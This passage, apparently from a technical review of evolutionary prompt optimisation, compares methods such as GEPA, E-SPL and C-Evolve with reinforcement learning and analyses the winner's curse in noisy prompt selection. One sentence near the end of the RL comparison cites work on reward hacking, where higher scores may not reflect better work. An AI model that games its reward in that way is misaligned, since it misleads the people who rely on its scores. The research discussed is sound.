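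A comparison in *BiomedXPro* (2025), which evolves prompts for models that diagnose disease from medical images, gave a similar result. Reusing only the top-scoring prompts often stalled the search until randomness in the proposer's output produced something new. Roulette-wheel selection made steadier progress than either reusing only the top scorers or choosing at random.

Wang and colleagues took agents from four finished pools and used each as a parent for further rewriting by the same process. The highest-scoring parent didn't produce the largest average improvement in any of the four pools. This is good evidence that a parent's current score is a poor guide to how much its children will gain. It doesn't show that always choosing the highest-scoring parent is wrong, because a weak parent has more room to improve and its children may still score lower.

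### Where the Pareto rule weakens

With right-or-wrong scoring, GEPA's rule works much like a roulette wheel. If at least one prompt has solved a task, the leaders on that task are the prompts that solve it, so a prompt's weight is the number of tasks it solves, just as on the wheel. (Tasks that no prompt has solved add the same amount to every weight, because all the prompts tie at zero.) The wheel would select A, B and C with probabilities 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and GEPA's rule differs only in removing B.

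That removal becomes rare as the selection set grows. According to *Mara Chain* (2026), a system that borrows GEPA's rule, the frontier eventually becomes the whole population. Suppose one prompt solves 90% of tasks, another solves 50%, and their results are independent. The probability that the weaker prompt solves a given task and the stronger one fails it is $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. The chance that this happens on none of the tasks is $0.95^4 = 81\%$ for four tasks, $0.95^{20} = 36\%$ for 20 tasks, and about one in five million for 300 tasks. Real results are not independent, since hard tasks are hard under any prompt, so domination is more common than in this example. But with 300 tasks, even a much worse prompt will usually stay on the frontier because of a lucky success on some task.

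With a large selection set and right-or-wrong scores, then, GEPA comes close to spinning a roulette wheel over every prompt it has ever accepted. This affects how to read the ablation. Greedy and beam search both concentrate on a few leaders, and Agrawal and colleagues didn't include a plain wheel or a random draw. Much of the Pareto rule's advantage could come from spreading the effort over more parents, with the protection of specialists like C adding little. (With graded scores, a prompt must equal the best score on a task to lead there, so the rule is choosier.)

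*Mara Chain* addresses the crowded frontier by removing dominated prompts and then capping the population at a top $N$. This keeps the population manageable, but a cap based on average scores would remove C first, which could bring back the original problem. Noise is harder to fix. *Mara Chain* also notes that a lucky batch can inflate the number of tasks a prompt leads on, while a better prompt may lead on none and never become a parent.

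Near-copies distort the weights too. If the population in the example gained two rewordings of A that solve the same three tasks, none of the three prompts would dominate another, and each would have a weight of 3. C's chance of becoming the next parent would fall from 1/4 to 1/10, even though C had not changed. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (Yoo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative that favours parents whose solved tasks complement one another. The paper's default is MAP-Elites, an older method that sorts candidates into niches by their characteristics and keeps the best in each, so a new candidate has to beat only the current best in its own niche.

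### Ratings for a solver that keeps changing

The rules so far assume that scores from different points in the search can be compared. In E-SPL they can't, because reinforcement learning changes the solver's weights after every batch of problems. A prompt that scored 60% earlier might score 65% now because the solver has improved or because the new problems are easier.

Zhang and colleagues therefore ignore the raw scores and use only the prompts' rankings. Each iteration compares three prompts on the same ten problems with the same weights, with five attempts per problem. TrueSkill, a rating system for game players, uses the rankings to give each prompt an estimated skill $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$. Ranking above a highly rated prompt raises $\mu$ more than ranking above a low-rated one, and $\sigma$ shrinks with more comparisons. Before each update, the program increases $\sigma$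 slightly, because old results are weaker evidence about a solver that has since changed.

To choose which prompts compete next, the program computes

$$\text{score}_i = \mu_i + \lambda \sigma_i, \qquad \lambda = 2.$$

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Without it, a good prompt that lost its first contest through bad luck might never get another. The bonus also gives new prompts an early trial. A mutated child inherits its parent's $\mu$, but its uncertainty rises to $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}$. If the parent has $\mu = 27$ and $\sigma = 2$, its score is 31, while the child starts ahead of it at about 31.5. If the child then keeps losing, its $\mu$ falls and the bonus shrinks.

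In E-SPL, a prompt's survival depends on its age, because only the ten newest prompts can compete. The search adds a mutated prompt in each iteration and a crossover in about one iteration in five, so a prompt stays eligible for roughly eight iterations, however high its rating. Its useful rules last longer only if its descendants inherit them. The age limit suits a changing solver because an old prompt may be out of date.

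Prompts' ratings in training predicted their relative performance on test problems. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a simpler alternative to TrueSkill, such as each prompt's average rank, so it's unclear how much the rating system itself contributes.

### Selecting groups of prompts

GEPA keeps varied prompts to find one good one. *C-Evolve* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps three varied prompts in the final system. Each prompt answers the question separately, and the system takes a majority vote. When answers are open-ended and votes can't be counted, a language model picks the most representative of the three answers.

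C-Evolve divides its population into three islands of up to ten prompts each. The islands evolve mostly in isolation, with 10% migration between them. During a warm-up stage, each prompt's fitness is its own score. In the voting stage, the program forms ten groups in every iteration, taking one prompt from each island, and measures how well each group's vote does. A prompt's voting score is the average result of the groups that included it. Its fitness is a moving average,

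$$s \leftarrow 0.8\, s + 0.2\, s_{\text{voting}},$$

so that recent partners count for more than partners that have since disappeared. When an island exceeds ten prompts, the one with the lowest fitness goes. At the end, the best prompt from each island joins the final group.

Voting rewards a different kind of variety from the Pareto rule, so a specialist like C from the earlier example is useful to GEPA as a parent but nearly useless to C-Evolve as a voter. If three prompts each solve two of three tasks and each misses a different one, a vote gets all three tasks right. But a vote among A, B and C would do worse than A alone. It would solve tasks 1 and 2 but fail tasks 3 and 4, where two of the three prompts are wrong.

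On IFBench, again with Qwen3-8B, Li and colleagues compared C-Evolve with an island search that selects prompts by their individual scores. The best prompts from that search's three islands scored 41.2%, 36.7% and 37.1%, and combining their answers also gave 41.2%. C-Evolve's three prompts scored 40.5%, 39.8% and 38.8% individually and 43.9% combined. Selecting prompts for how well they work together therefore produced a slightly weaker best prompt but a higher combined score, as intended, though the combined score is higher by only eight questions out of 294.

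A further test shows how easily selection can reward luck. Scoring each prompt by its best result in any group, instead of its average across groups, lowered accuracy from 42.9% to 38.4%.

C-Evolve also beat GEPA on all three benchmarks they shared, but this comparison is much less informative. Li and colleagues reused GEPA's published prompts without running its search again, and they compared three answers per question from C-Evolve with one from GEPA. They didn't test the obvious, simpler alternative of sampling three answers from a single good prompt and taking a vote.

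### What diversity costs

Every prompt added to a population must be scored, and comparing prompts task by task requires running them all on the same tasks. GEPA's budget for HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B was 6,871 rollouts. After scoring the seed, the search could accept at most 21 children at 306 rollouts each, and fewer because rejected children also used rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues calculate that the proposer had learned from only 79 to 737 rollouts, depending on the task, by the time the search reached its best prompt.

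Larger populations need far more rollouts. A typical Promptbreeder run, with 50 members, batches of 100 questions and 20 generations, takes about 100,000. Such a run processed roughly 300 million tokens in 12 hours, and a run with GPT-3.5 cost around $200. C-Evolve creates three prompts per iteration and scores each on 300 questions, so 100 iterations on IFBench take about 90,000 rollouts, compared with GEPA's budget of 3,593 on the same benchmark. Forming the voting groups adds little to this, because the program stores each prompt's answers and recombines them. E-SPL gets its scores from rollouts that reinforcement learning needs anyway, although it makes 15 attempts at each problem, compared with five for its standard training baseline.

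Agrawal and colleagues suggest scoring each prompt on fewer tasks, which saves computation but makes the choices noisier. Yoo and colleagues had a strong reason to try this, since their data-analysis agent took 3 to 10 minutes to answer a single question, and one pass through 300 questions took 15 to 50 hours of agent time. They test each candidate on some of the questions and estimate its results on the rest from its results on similar ones. These estimates would tend to miss a specialist like C, because its failures on other tasks wouldn't predict its success on task 4.

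Another way is to reject more children before the full test. GEPA does this with little compute by first trying each child on three tasks. But Wang and colleagues replayed admission decisions on fixed pools of candidates and found that stricter rules can throw away useful alternatives.

Whether the extra variety is worthwhile may depend on the proposer. E-SPL starts from a single prompt and lets only ten compete, yet Zhang and colleagues report that the population seldom collapsed into prompts with the same meaning, because their models kept drawing new lessons from new mistakes. Incorrect lessons were a more common problem.

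## How much do evolved prompts gain, and how do they compare with training the weights?

On held-out tasks, evolved prompts have scored roughly 0 to 31 percentage points higher than their seed prompts. The gains tend to be largest where the seed prompt left out information the solver needed. In one well-known comparison, evolution also beat reinforcement learning with far fewer rollouts, although most of that lead comes from two benchmarks.

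### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with an RL method on six benchmarks, using Qwen3-8B as the solver and held-out tasks for the final scores. They had used four of the benchmarks to compare rules for choosing parents, and the other two, AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math, test mathematics.

The RL method was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). At each step, the solver attempts four tasks 12 times each. Training then raises the probability of attempts that scored above their task's average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. Over 500 steps this takes 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, compared with 1,839 to 7,051 for GEPA. The comparison also included MIPROv2, a prompt optimiser that proposes instructions and worked examples, then uses a statistical model of past scores to pick a good combination.

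| Benchmark | Seed | MIPROv2 | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 55.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 |
| IFBench | 36.90 | 36.22 | 35.88 | 38.61 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 47.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 81.55 | 86.66 | 91.85 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.33 | 20.00 | 38.00 | 32.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 46.60 | 51.26 | 51.95 |
| Average | 45.23 | 47.84 | 48.91 | 54.85 |

On average, GEPA gained 9.6 percentage points and GRPO gained 3.7. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA leads by 6 points on average and by up to 19. But more than 90% of the average lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, which both require the system to find several Wikipedia articles. On the other four benchmarks, GEPA leads by an average of about 0.7 points.

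GRPO scored higher than GEPA on AIME-2025, 38% to 32%. That set has only 30 problems, with five attempts at each, so the gap is nine attempts out of 150. GEPA's gain on IFBench is similarly small, at five responses out of 294. IFBench's held-out set uses kinds of formatting constraint that don't appear in the training tasks, which may be why neither method helped much.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model on which they did no RL. The average rose from 53.0% with the seed prompts to 65.2%. MIPROv2 reached 58.7%, and TextGrad, which rewrites prompts using textual gradients, reached 59.1% with a similar rollout budget. HotpotQA again contributed the most, rising from 38% to 69%, but GEPA improved all six benchmarks, whereas TextGrad lowered the score on AIME-2025. The six GEPA runs cost $86 in total. (The prompts evolved with Qwen3-8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's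 scores.)

### Evolving the prompt while training the weights

E-SPL does both at once. Zhang and colleagues tested it in three mathematics settings with DeepSeek-v3.1, and in one setting where gpt-oss-120b answered questions with a search engine. These are success rates on held-out problems:

| Training problems → held-out problems | Original model | Evolution only | RL only (GRPO) | E-SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
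| 100 DAPO problems → AIME 2025 | 48.6 | 57.3 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| Earlier HMMT contests → HMMT November 2025 | 39.3 | 48.6 | 50.0 | 52.7 |
| AIME 2022–2024 → BeyondAIME | 36.5 | 40.0 | 38.8 | 45.1 |
| Search questions → new search questions | – | 34.0 | 44.2 | 48.6 |

The combination did best in all four settings. Its largest lead over RL alone was on BeyondAIME, whose problems are at least as hard as those in AIME.

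E-SPL makes three times as many attempts per problem as the RL baseline in the table, so Zhang and colleagues also trained with GRPO using the same number of attempts as E-SPL. That raised GRPO's scores to only 39.2% on BeyondAIME and 50.5% on HMMT. Three runs of E-SPL on BeyondAIME averaged 44.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so E-SPL's lead there is unlikely to be due to a lucky run.

The other results are less certain. Most come from single runs, and the search test has only 64 questions, on which E-SPL beat RL by about three. The table also slightly favors E-SPL on HMMT and BeyondAIME, because it shows the better of two versions, one with crossover and one without. Adding crossover raised the score from 51.6% to 52.7% on HMMT but lowered it from 45.1% to 44.5% on BeyondAIME.

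The evolution-only column shows roughly how much gain is lost when the weights stay fixed. Evolution alone achieved about 70% of E-SPL's gain over the original model on AIME and HMMT, and about 40% on BeyondAIME. On search, it scored ten points below RL.

One pass of prompt evolution followed by RL reached 58.1% on AIME 2025, 2.5 points below E-SPL. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that E-SPL's proposer is always given the current solver's latest mistakes, whereas a prompt evolved beforehand addresses mistakes the solver made before RL changed it.

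### A test with newer models

Newer models may already do much of what an evolved prompt would tell them to do. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, both run locally on Apple computers. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the revisions, starting from deliberately minimal one-line prompts.

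They compared GEPA with a hand-written prompt and with SkillOpt, which edits a single document of advice in the solver's context and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on a selection set. The mathematics scores below are the percentage of exact matches on 250 competition problems from MATH-500. The HotpotQA scores measure word overlap with the reference answer on 500 questions.

| Solver and benchmark | Seed | GEPA | SkillOpt | Hand-written |
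|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, MATH-500 | 85.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, MATH-500 | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 86.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, HotpotQA | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, HotpotQA | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 79.7 |

Both of GEPA's gains on MATH-500 remained significant after correction for eight comparisons, but SkillOpt's did not. SkillOpt also significantly lowered both models' scores on HotpotQA. GEPA made no significant difference on HotpotQA, and with Qwen it returned the seed prompt.

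Giummarra and colleagues' results don't show that newer models have nothing left to gain on HotpotQA, because their task differed from the one in which GEPA added 20 points for Qwen3-8B. Agrawal and colleagues' system had to search Wikipedia for the relevant articles, whereas Giummarra and colleagues gave the solver ten paragraphs that already included the two it needed. Advice about writing a second search query, which made up most of the evolved prompt quoted earlier, would have been useless to that solver.

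The main results come from one search per combination of solver, benchmark and method, so GEPA's gain could vary a good deal between runs. An earlier run of the whole procedure with Qwen raised the MATH-500 score from 80.4% to 85.2%, but 40 requests failed with the seed prompt and 26 with GEPA's.

### What the extra points consist of

DeepSeek's improvement on MATH-500 came mostly from giving answers within the token limit and in the expected format. Giummarra and colleagues examined every problem whose result changed. Eighteen went from wrong to right under GEPA's prompt, and four went from right to wrong. Under the seed prompt, the solver had reached its 4,096-token limit without answering in 12 of the 18. In the other six, its answer had been mathematically correct but in the wrong format, such as "106" where the scoring program expected a degree sign.

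GEPA's prompt included the expected formats and an instruction for the solver to output only the final answer. Giummarra and colleagues found no case where the prompt corrected faulty reasoning, although the 12 empty responses contained no reasoning to check. With Qwen, 22 problems went from wrong to right and three went from right to wrong. Only one request timed out under each prompt, so timeouts don't explain that gain, but it is unclear whether the reasoning improved.

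These gains are useful to a developer whose software needs answers in a fixed format, but they don't show that a prompt made a model better at mathematics.

Prompts can also supply facts the solver lacks. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a new type of AMD chip, with up to ten attempts per program and feedback such as compiler errors. The programs used 4.25% of the chip's vector-processing capacity on average, and a single evolved prompt raised this to 26.85%. During the search, errors triggered look-ups in technical manuals, so the proposer could copy the relevant rules into the prompt. But the search used the same tasks as the final evaluation, so the result doesn't show how well the prompt would work on new programs.

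Third, an evolved prompt can supply a procedure that the solver can follow but doesn't adopt unprompted. E-SPL's evolved search prompt includes instructions for gpt-oss-120b to mark a result as verified only if the exact target phrase appears in a reliable source, and to change the query if no result qualifies.

Other improvements seem to require changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues distinguish declarative knowledge, which a prompt can state, from procedural knowledge, which is closer to a skill acquired through practice. Suppose RL changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ while the solver uses a prompt $s_{\text{old}}$. They describe the procedural part as the gap that remains between the original model with the best new prompt, $s_{\text{new}}$, and the trained model with the old one:

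$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid \theta, s_{\text{new}})\ \|\ p(\cdot \mid \theta', s_{\text{old}})\big).$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero only if they are identical. Zhang and colleagues say that this gap never closes, but they offer this as an intuition and didn't measure it. Two models can also word their answers differently and be equally accurate, so a gap in probabilities doesn't always mean a gap in scores.

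The ten-point deficit on search is more direct evidence that the prompts were missing something. Even so, there may be a prompt as good as the trained weights that the evolutionary search failed to find.

### Was the RL baseline strong?

GRPO may not have done as well as it could have in Agrawal and colleagues' comparison. After 24,000 rollouts, it had barely learned two of the tasks, gaining one point on HotpotQA and losing one on IFBench. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also tried training all the weights, but only on a simplified version of HoVer, where GEPA's lead was similar. They adjusted the main training settings by hand and validated every 20 steps so they could stop training early.

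The 500-step run also accumulated gradients over 20 steps before each update. The description is ambiguous, but if both numbers count the same kind of step, the weights changed only 25 times.

The two methods also had different information. On HotpotQA, GEPA's proposer received feedback naming the documents the system had failed to find, while GRPO received only a score. Being able to use such feedback is an advantage of reflection, but the difference in information keeps the comparison from isolating the effect of changing prompts instead of weights. The advantage should be smaller where evaluation produces only a right-or-wrong score.

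E-SPL's search experiment, which also drew on HotpotQA questions, had the opposite result, with RL at 44.2% and evolution at 34.0%. One possible reason is the starting prompt. Agrawal and colleagues' seed didn't tell the solver that a first search had already happened, so adding a sentence or two could fix a serious problem. Zhang and colleagues started from a prompt that already explained how to search, reconsider and search again, with a worked example. The solvers and search systems also differed, so this is only a guess.

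Agrawal later co-wrote *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), which is less optimistic about prompts alone. The researchers write that prompt optimisation typically can't match the gains from updating the weights. They alternated GEPA with RL, mostly on Qwen3-8B, and compared the combination with each method alone on mathematics, code-output prediction and a hard version of HoVer. RL could run for up to 1,500 steps. The combination reached a higher average performance across the three tasks than either method alone.

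A curve fitted to the scores from each run gave an estimate of where training would level off. The estimated ceilings were 43.0% for RL and 47.4% for the combination on code, 46.4% and 49.2% on mathematics, and 17.3% and 25.0% on HoVer. These are partly extrapolations, but the combination had also passed RL's best measured score on all three tasks.

Training the weights can have side effects that changing a prompt avoids. When Tiwari and colleagues trained a model with RL on mathematics and then started a new RL run on HoVer, its accuracy fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there. A model trained on mathematics with the combined method learned HoVer almost as well as one with no previous RL. A prompt can be deleted when the task changes, but undoing RL requires an earlier copy of the weights.

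Evolution seems better when rollouts are scarce, the weights are inaccessible or the seed prompt omits something important. With a larger budget and access to the weights, RL often matches or beats it, and combining the two has done better than either alone. These comparisons assume that a higher score means better work. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compares GEPA and RL in environments where that assumption may be false.

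### Would extra attempts do as well?

A search spends thousands of rollouts to improve a prompt, and a developer could spend them on letting the solver try each question several times instead. None of the benchmark comparisons above gave the seed prompt this option. The closest test concerns whole agent harnesses, not prompts alone. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, gave each method five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out on a computer's command line. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, starting from a harness with a single command-line tool. The table shows average success rates over the three models:

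| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One harness evolved across all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| A separate harness adapted to each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Without tests, the model itself chose the best of its five independent attempts, and this still beat evolving the harness by almost five points. With tests, a task counted as solved if any of the five attempts passed. A single attempt with the evolved harness succeeded 69.7% of the time, only two points more than with the original harness, so most of the apparent gain from evolution came from having more attempts.

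Wang, Zhu and colleagues also evolved a harness on 45 of the tasks, used ten others to choose a version and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 was 63.2% before and after evolution. With so few tasks and only two runs of each, the test could have missed an improvement of several points.

This is a serious objection to claims about evolved agents, but it applies less clearly to system prompts. Five rounds is a short search, and editing tools and code creates more ways to break an agent than editing text. Terminal-Bench may also leave little to improve, since a basic prompt and a command line are enough for most of the tasks the models can solve.

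Adapting the harness worked much better on unfamiliar games with detailed feedback. On ARC-AGI-3, where the agent has to work out each game's rules and goals by playing, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness, 59.3 when it could update its memory during play, and 77.5 when it could also write skills and tools. The memory, which is the part most like an evolving prompt, accounted for almost half of the gain. But each harness was adapted to one game, so the experiment doesn't show that it would help on others.

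An evolved prompt also has a cost advantage that a test on a fixed set of tasks doesn't measure. The developer pays for the search once, but for extra attempts on every request. Making five attempts instead of one adds four rollouts per request, so GEPA's 6,871-rollout search on HotpotQA would cost about as much as the extra attempts on 1,700 requests. After that, the evolved prompt is cheaper if it is as accurate as five attempts and no more expensive to run.

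Longer prompts cost more to run. In Giummarra and colleagues' test with Qwen on MATH-500, GEPA's prompt increased the average input from about 163 tokens to 1,414. The answers became shorter and arrived about 31% faster, but total tokens per answer still rose by 63%. Five attempts would use many more tokens than that. For a busy application, the evolved prompt would probably be cheaper, but for a few hundred difficult questions it may be better to skip the search and sample more answers.

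## Why does the winning prompt score higher than it deserves?

A search returns the prompt with the highest score on the selection set, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually due partly to luck. The luck doesn't carry over to new tasks, so the winner tends to score lower on them. This is called the winner's curse. It can inflate the apparent gain by 20 points or more with a selection set of 16 tasks, but usually adds only a few points with 256.

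Nearly all the gains in the previous section were measured on held-out tasks, but the scores a developer watches during a search are not, and they can overstate how good the winning prompt is. *SPLICE* (2026) gives an example from SST-5, a set of film reviews to rate on a five-step scale. From the seed prompt to the final prompt, the score rose from 54.0% to 59.9% on the selection set, but only from 56.2% to 56.3% on the held-out set.

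We can measure the error in two ways. Inflation is a prompt's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy, and it is 3.6 points for the final prompt. Overstatement is the gain measured on the selection set minus the held-out gain, and it is 5.8 points. Overstatement is larger here because the seed prompt did unusually badly on the selection tasks, which made the improvement look bigger.

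### The best of several noisy scores

Suppose a search has written several prompts, and each would solve exactly 60% of all possible tasks. The solver tries each prompt on 16 tasks. A prompt's score will vary around 60% with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{16}} \approx 12.2 \text{ points}.$$

If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best of $K$ scores will exceed 60% by $\kappa_K$ standard errors on average, where $\kappa_K$ is the average of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. $\kappa_K$ is about 1.03 for four prompts and 1.77 for 16, so on average the best of four scores about 12.6 points too high and the best of 16 about 21.7.

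| Average top score (true accuracy 60%) | Best of 4 prompts | Best of 16 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tasks | 72.6% | 81.7% |
| 256 tasks | 63.2% | 65.4% |

With 256 tasks the standard error is a quarter as large, so the excess falls to 3.2 and 5.4 points. The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from four prompts to 16 adds about three-quarters of a standard error.

Each of these scores is unbiased on its own, and the bias comes entirely from picking the highest. Smith and Winkler (2006) proved in *The Optimizer's Curse* that, in any kind of decision, someone who chooses the option with the best estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their example, quoted in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero. If the estimates have a standard deviation of one, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average.

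The luck is mainly in which tasks ended up in the selection set. If the solver always gives the same answer to the same input, a prompt that solves 13 of the 16 tasks will solve the same 13 every time, so repeating the test won't reveal that its score was lucky. If the solver samples its answers at random, the score also depends on luck in the sampling, which repeating the test does reduce.

A small set can also fail to separate prompts that differ in quality. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two sets of prompts for checking whether a source supports a claim both scored 16 out of 24 on the development set, but differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out examples.

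### When prompts differ and share an opponent

Real candidates are not equally good, and their errors are not independent, because the solver tries them on the same tasks and the program compares them with the same current prompt. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model both complications. Suppose a generation produces $K$ new prompts. The measured gain of prompt $k$ over the current one is

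$$\hat{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k + c + \eta_k.$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the true gain of candidate $k$, and the true gains have a standard deviation of $s$ across candidates. All candidates share the error $c$. If the current prompt happened to do badly on these tasks, every candidate looks better than it is. The error $\eta_k$ is due to candidate $k$'s own luck and has a standard deviation of $e_\eta$.

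The shared error can't change which candidate wins, because it moves them all together. The winner is the one with the largest sum of true gain and individual luck. On average its measured gain overstates its true gain by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{\Delta}_{\text{win}} - \Delta_{\text{win}}\big] = (1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K + \mathbb{E}[c], \qquad \sigma^2 = s^2 + e_\eta^2, \quad h^2 = \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

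$h^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. If all the candidates are equally good, $h^2$ is zero and the first term becomes $e_\eta \kappa_K$, as in the example with 60% prompts. If the candidates differ greatly and the measurement is precise, $h^2$ is close to one and the term is close to zero. The same reasoning gives the breeder's equation, which predicts how much of the selected animals' advantage will appear in their offspring. The average of $c$ is zero as long as the selection tasks are fresh.

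For example, suppose the true gains of four candidates have a spread of 7 points and the individual error with 16 tasks is also 7 points. The formula then gives an overstatement of about 5 points. With 256 tasks, the individual error falls to 1.75 points and the overstatement to less than half a point. A larger set reduces the overstatement by a larger factor when the candidates really differ than when they are all alike.

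To test the formula, Hu and Tang scored every candidate in some of their runs on 600 extra tasks, then used some of those tasks to pick winners and the rest to measure how good the winners were. With 16 tasks for picking, 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate was real, depending on the model and task. The formula's predictions of that share were off by an average of 6 percentage points across set sizes from 8 to 256 tasks.

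Most programs replace the current prompt only if the measured gain is positive. This rule increases the overstatement when most rewrites are harmful, as they were in these runs after the first generation, because a harmful rewrite passes only if the measurement error favors it by more than the harm it does. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 7 points and the standard error of the measurement is also 7 points. It will pass about 16% of the time, and when it does, it will appear to gain nearly 4 points on average.

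### What happens when the search reuses its tasks

The formula assumes new selection tasks in every generation, but most searches use one set throughout. In those searches, the current prompt has already won on the same tasks, so the luck in its score carries over into every later comparison.

Suppose the current prompt has a true accuracy of 60% but scores 70% on the selection set. A child with a true accuracy of 65% and ordinary luck scores 65%, so the program rejects it even though it is better. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. In their formula, the average of $c$ becomes negative after the first selection. The parent's inflated score keeps out some harmful rewrites as well as some good ones. The effect is weaker if children inherit their parent's luck, which is plausible when they keep most of its wording.

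Hu and Tang's runs fit this account. With 16 tasks, prompts that replaced the seed in the first generation overstated their gain by 9.1 points on average, close to the model's prediction of 9.0. Prompts that replaced an earlier winner overstated theirs by 5.2 points, whereas a fresh set would have given about 9.7. But the first-generation prediction was this close only on average over four settings, and in single settings it was off by up to 6 points. Hu and Tang also didn't isolate lock-in from other explanations.

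Later winners each add less inflation to the score, but it accumulates. With 16 tasks, the current prompt's inflation exceeded the seed's by an average of 7.6 points in the first three generations, 11.8 in the next seven and 13.6 in the last ten. With 256 tasks, the difference rose from zero to only 1.7 points.

Drawing new tasks in each generation, as Promptbreeder does, should prevent lock-in, but it also gives harmful rewrites a new chance to score well by luck each time. Hu and Tang tried it with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 64 tasks from TREC, a dataset of questions to sort into 50 types. Over three runs, the search accepted 33 prompts with redrawing and 16 without it. It gained 14.4 points on held-out tasks with redrawing and 21.3 without it. Three runs are too few to establish that redrawing is worse, but they provide no evidence that it solves the problem.

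### A pre-registered test

Hu and Tang then ran a larger study, writing down the design and hypotheses before the first run. They evolved system prompts, using the same small model as solver and proposer. The seed prompts were single sentences such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, the proposer read the current prompt and four failures, then wrote four new versions. The program switched to the best new version if it scored higher than the current prompt.

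The experiment used TREC, GSM8K and Banking77. In Banking77, the solver sorts messages from bank customers into 77 categories. The failures came from a separate feedback set of 256 tasks, so the size of the selection set affected only the choice of prompts, not what the proposer could learn. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 held-out tasks and repeated each condition eight times.

| Solver and task | Inflation with 16 / 64 / 256 selection tasks | Held-out gain with 16 / 64 / 256 selection tasks |
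|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, TREC | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TREC | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 |

With 16 tasks, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on held-out data. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. This decrease was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77.

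A small selection set can make a search look successful when it hasn't improved the prompt. In the Banking77 runs with 16 tasks, the selection score rose by an average of 12.5 points over the search, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6.

A larger set also led to clearly better prompts on TREC, but not on GSM8K. When the set grew from 16 tasks to 256, held-out gains on TREC rose by 10.5 points for the smaller model and 6.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K they rose by 1.6 points, which is within the noise. One likely reason is that GSM8K left little room for improvement, since no version of the search gained more than about 3 points on it. More accurate scores can't help much if the proposer never writes a much better prompt.

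A stronger proposer didn't remove the inflation. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the prompts for the 1.5B solver, held-out gains on TREC rose to between 26 and 33 points, but with 16 selection tasks the final score was still 22 points too high.

### The same bias in GEPA and MIPROv2

The searches in that study kept one prompt at a time. Hu and Tang also tested GEPA, which keeps a varied population of prompts, with Qwen3.5-4B as the solver and Qwen3.8-27B as the proposer. Each figure is an average over five runs of about 1,000 rollouts.

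| Task | Gain on selection set, 16 tasks | Real gain | Gain on selection set, 256 tasks | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

With 16 tasks, about half of the apparent gain was real on TREC, and almost none was on Banking77. With 256 tasks, the gain on the selection set never differed from the real gain by more than about 3 points, and on TREC it was slightly smaller.

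The real gains were about the same with either set, however. Scoring a prompt on 16 tasks uses few rollouts, so within 1,000 rollouts the proposer could produce about ten times as many rewrites as with 256 tasks, which probably made up for the less reliable choices. In further runs of 2,250 rollouts on TREC, the searches with 16 tasks accumulated 91 prompts and those with 256 tasks only nine. The smaller set badly overstated the gain, showing 45.0 points when the real gain was 18.5, but the prompts it selected were still nearly as good as those selected with the larger set, which showed a gain of 17.0 points when the real gain was 19.0.

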